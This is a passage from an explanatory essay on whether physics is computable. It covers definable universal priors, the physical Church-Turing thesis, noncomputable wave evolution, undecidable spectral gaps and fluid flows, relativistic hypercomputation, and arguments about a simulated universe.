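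This prior still gives zero weight to a device that would determine whether any statement of set theory is true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of set theory can define truth for all of set theory, so the device has no description in the language. Dai considers such a device very unlikely but not impossible.

Dai later used Berry's paradox to extend the objection to every definable prior. One prior dominates another if some positive constant c makes its probability for each object at least c times the other's. A universal prior should dominate all its rivals, so that it never falls behind any of them by more than a fixed factor. But every prior P over infinitely many objects has a rival that it doesn't dominate. Dai uses extremely small probabilities, but ordinary ones work too:

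1. Let x₁ be the first object whose probability under P is below 1/4.
2. Let x₂ be the next object whose probability is below 1/16, x₃ the next whose probability is below 1/64, and so on. Such objects always exist, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1.
3. Define a rival prior that gives x₁ probability 1/2, x₂ probability 1/4, x₃ probability 1/8, and so on.
4. The rival gives xₙ more than 2ⁿ times the probability that P does. No constant c works for every n, so P doesn't dominate the rival.

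If P can be defined, so can the rival, though possibly only in a richer language. Tarski's theorem leads to an endless hierarchy of such languages, each able to define truth for the ones below it.

Abram Demski answered that the length of a description may not be the only thing that determines its probability, but this doesn't affect the version above, which doesn't involve length. He also answered that "the universal prior" may be ill-defined, like other phrases that refer to every level of the hierarchy at once. He agreed that, even so, any particular candidate is still easy to defeat.

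Yudkowsky avoided the problem by requiring only that the universal mixture match computable predictors. Demski objected that some other noncomputable distributions dominate the mixture, so the mixture isn't the only distribution that meets this goal. Dai added that if physics were noncomputable, people might build hypercomputers, use them to think and predict better than the mixture.

The Berry argument applies to every definable prior, so it can't show which one to choose. The reasons for choosing a computable prior have to come from elsewhere, such as physics.

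### The physical Church-Turing thesis

The original Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following a fixed method with pencil and paper. The physical thesis is about nature. In the version in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (2011), a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three strengths:

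- Every aspect of every physical system is computable.
- A Turing machine can simulate every physical system.
- A Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes.

If radioactive decay is truly random and continues for ever, the strongest version is almost certainly false because, as with the coin, a program can match the probabilities but can't print the resulting sequence.

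According to *Computing over the Reals*, a device could refute the weakest version only if there were a computable method for turning a question into a state of the device, and another for turning the device's later state into the answer. Complicated behaviour alone is not enough. A random sequence, for example, doesn't qualify, because there is no way to give it a question as input.

*Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) gives two grounds for the thesis: all attempts to solve the halting problem physically have failed, and computers have simulated a great many physical systems. Some researchers have suggested treating the thesis as a law of physics, like the ban on perpetual motion. The evidence is substantial, but it comes from finite experiments, whose results always fit some computable theory.

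Robin Gandy tried to derive the thesis from more basic assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes his 1980 proof that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies four axioms, even one with many parts working in parallel. The axioms reflect a lower limit on the size of the parts and an upper limit on how fast effects can travel. The proof covers only deterministic devices that work in discrete steps, so it doesn't show whether a Turing machine can simulate continuous or quantum systems.

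Quantum computers don't threaten the Church-Turing thesis, because an ordinary program can simulate them, very slowly, by multiplying matrices. But the general rules of quantum theory also permit noncomputable measurements. Michael Nielsen described one that, applied to a system in state number n, gives 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. He concluded that either such measurements are physically impossible or the thesis needs revision. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* replies that the original thesis is about human calculation, so it can't rule out a measurement. Nobody knows how to build an instrument that makes this measurement, and the mathematics doesn't show that one could be built.

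### A wave with a noncomputable height

The wave equation is a standard equation of physics that describes, for example, how sound spreads through space. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying this equation can start with a computable shape and have a noncomputable one a moment later.

We can see how with a wave that starts at rest and has the same height f(r) at every point at distance r from a centre. If it travels one metre per second, its height at the centre after one second is f(1) + f′(1), where f′(1) is the slope of the starting shape at a distance of one metre. For each program n that halts, at step t, we add this ripple to the shape:

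2^(−n) × 2^(−t) × sin(2^t × (r − 1)).

(The ripples can fade out away from r = 1.)

The starting shape is computable. Running the first k programs for k steps gives f(r) to within 2/2ᵏ, because the ripples we miss are tiny. But every ripple is steep for its height. At r = 1, the ripple for program n has height 0 and slope 1/2ⁿ. The height at the centre after one second is therefore the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all programs that halt. The nth binary digit of this number is 1 exactly when program n halts, so no program can compute it.

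This example concerns the wave's evolution itself, since the noncomputable value appears at a definite place after one second. But it depends on calling the starting shape computable because a program can calculate its heights to any precision, even though no program can do the same for its slopes. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved in 2002 that if a program also receives the slopes to any desired precision, it can compute the later wave.

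The example is also very fragile. An error in the starting height can be too small for any given instrument to detect and still greatly change the height at the centre. In air or water, ripples cannot be shorter than the distance between molecules. Only programs that halt within some fixed number of steps could therefore contribute to the sum, which would make it computable. Even in an ideal medium, reading the nth digit would require a measurement accurate to about 1/2ⁿ.

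### Infinite materials and endless flows

Most other undecidability results in physics concern systems that a program can emulate. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf studied the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. They modelled materials as square grids of quantum particles that interact only with their neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. They constructed a rule for each program so that whether the program halts determines whether a gap remains as the grid grows without limit.

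For any finite grid, a program can compute the energies to any precision and emulate how the particles evolve, but no program can decide what happens in the limit. No computable formula can give a grid size that is always large enough to reveal the answer, because a program could then solve the halting problem by examining a grid of that size. Physicists could study larger and larger samples of such a material and see no sign of a gap closing or opening, yet the gap could still close or open at the next size up.

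Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved in 2021 that no program can decide, in general, whether a quantum system settles into thermal equilibrium. This question, too, involves unlimited time and system size.

In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of an ideal, frictionless fluid that simulates a universal Turing machine. The flow fills a curved three-dimensional space. A particle's position on a disc encodes the machine's tape and state, and each time the flow carries the particle back to the disc, its new position encodes the next step. The particle reaches a certain region if and only if the machine halts. Given the flow and a starting point, a program can follow the particle for any finite time, but no program can decide for every starting point whether the particle will ever reach the region.

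The position has to store the whole tape in its digits, so distant cells correspond to extremely small distances. As the head moves, those digits begin to affect the computation, and a tiny error at the start can grow until it changes the result. Real fluids consist of molecules, which limits how much tape they could store this way. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* says more generally that embedding a universal Turing machine in a physical system creates undecidable questions, but that physical resources are always finite. *Computing over the Reals* leaves open whether any robust physical system is hard to simulate.

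| System | What no program can determine | Can a program emulate it for finite times? |
|---|---|---|
| Pour-El and Richards's wave | Its height at one point after one second | Yes, if it also receives the slopes |
| Quantum materials | Whether a gap remains at unlimited size | Yes, for any finite sample |
| Ideal fluid | Whether a particle ever reaches a region | Yes |
| Nielsen's measurement | The result of a measurement in state n, for every n | No, if such a measurement is possible |

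### An endless computation in the past

General relativity offers another possible way to solve the halting problem. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run for an infinite time by its own clock, while an observer needs only a finite time by theirs to reach a point whose past contains the whole computation. The computer runs a program and sends the observer a signal if the program halts. If the observer reaches that point without receiving a signal, the program never halts.

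Borsten and Kim note in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) that such spacetimes include some standard solutions of Einstein's equations, among them certain rotating, charged black holes. They argue that quantum effects prevent anyone from using these spacetimes this way.

Their simplest case needs no black hole. An observer who accelerates away from a computer and later meets it again has aged less than the computer. But an accelerating observer experiences empty space as warm, an effect named after the physicist William Unruh, and greater acceleration means more heat. Let α be the computer's running time divided by the observer's time τ. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, then in units where the constants of nature equal 1,

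α ≤ sinh(πTτ)/(πTτ), so ln α ≤ πTτ.

At room temperature, this limit would allow the advantage to grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. But α is still finite, and solving the halting problem requires an infinite running time, because no computable deadline is long enough for every program.

Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several curved spacetimes. Their wider argument relies partly on conjectures about quantum gravity, and they assume that the observer has a body. They leave aside observers who consist only of information and could travel as light.

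### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no algorithm could produce our universe:

1. An algorithmic theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system with finitely many axioms. It would be consistent and able to express arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language would have no proof.
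3. Some of these statements would correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete theory therefore needs an extra, non-algorithmic source of truths.
5. A simulation is algorithmic, so it would leave those truths out. The universe is therefore "definitely not a simulation".

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that a program can carry out rules without proving every truth about their results. In Conway's Game of Life, no program can decide for every pattern whether it will eventually settle down, but a simple program can always compute the next generation. Redden concludes that undecidability would prevent simulation only if getting from one state of nature to the next required solving an undecidable problem.

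This objection is correct. However, Redden also writes that the Church-Turing thesis is the reason nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically possible. The original thesis doesn't apply to physical devices, and the physical version is the claim in dispute.

*Timeless Projection and Counterspace* raises the related objection that Faizal and colleagues confuse computing every truth about the universe's deepest layer with approximating what observers can measure.

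Step 3 is also weak because Gödel's theorem provides unprovable statements about arithmetic, and Faizal and colleagues don't show that any of them describes a black hole's state. If a black hole has finitely many possible states, as its finite entropy suggests, then some program prints the correct state, even if no theory proves which program that is.

Faizal and colleagues also cite the undecidability of the spectral gap and of thermal equilibrium as evidence that nature contains non-algorithmic truths. But those results concern infinite size or endless time, and a simulator would have to produce only the finite samples and finite periods that occur. Their extra source of truths doesn't help the argument either, because they define it as something no algorithm can reproduce and then assume it is part of physics.

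Even if our physics were noncomputable, step 5 would rule out only simulators that run ordinary programs. A simulator in a universe with a halting oracle could run the halting quiz and give the people inside its simulation a working black box.
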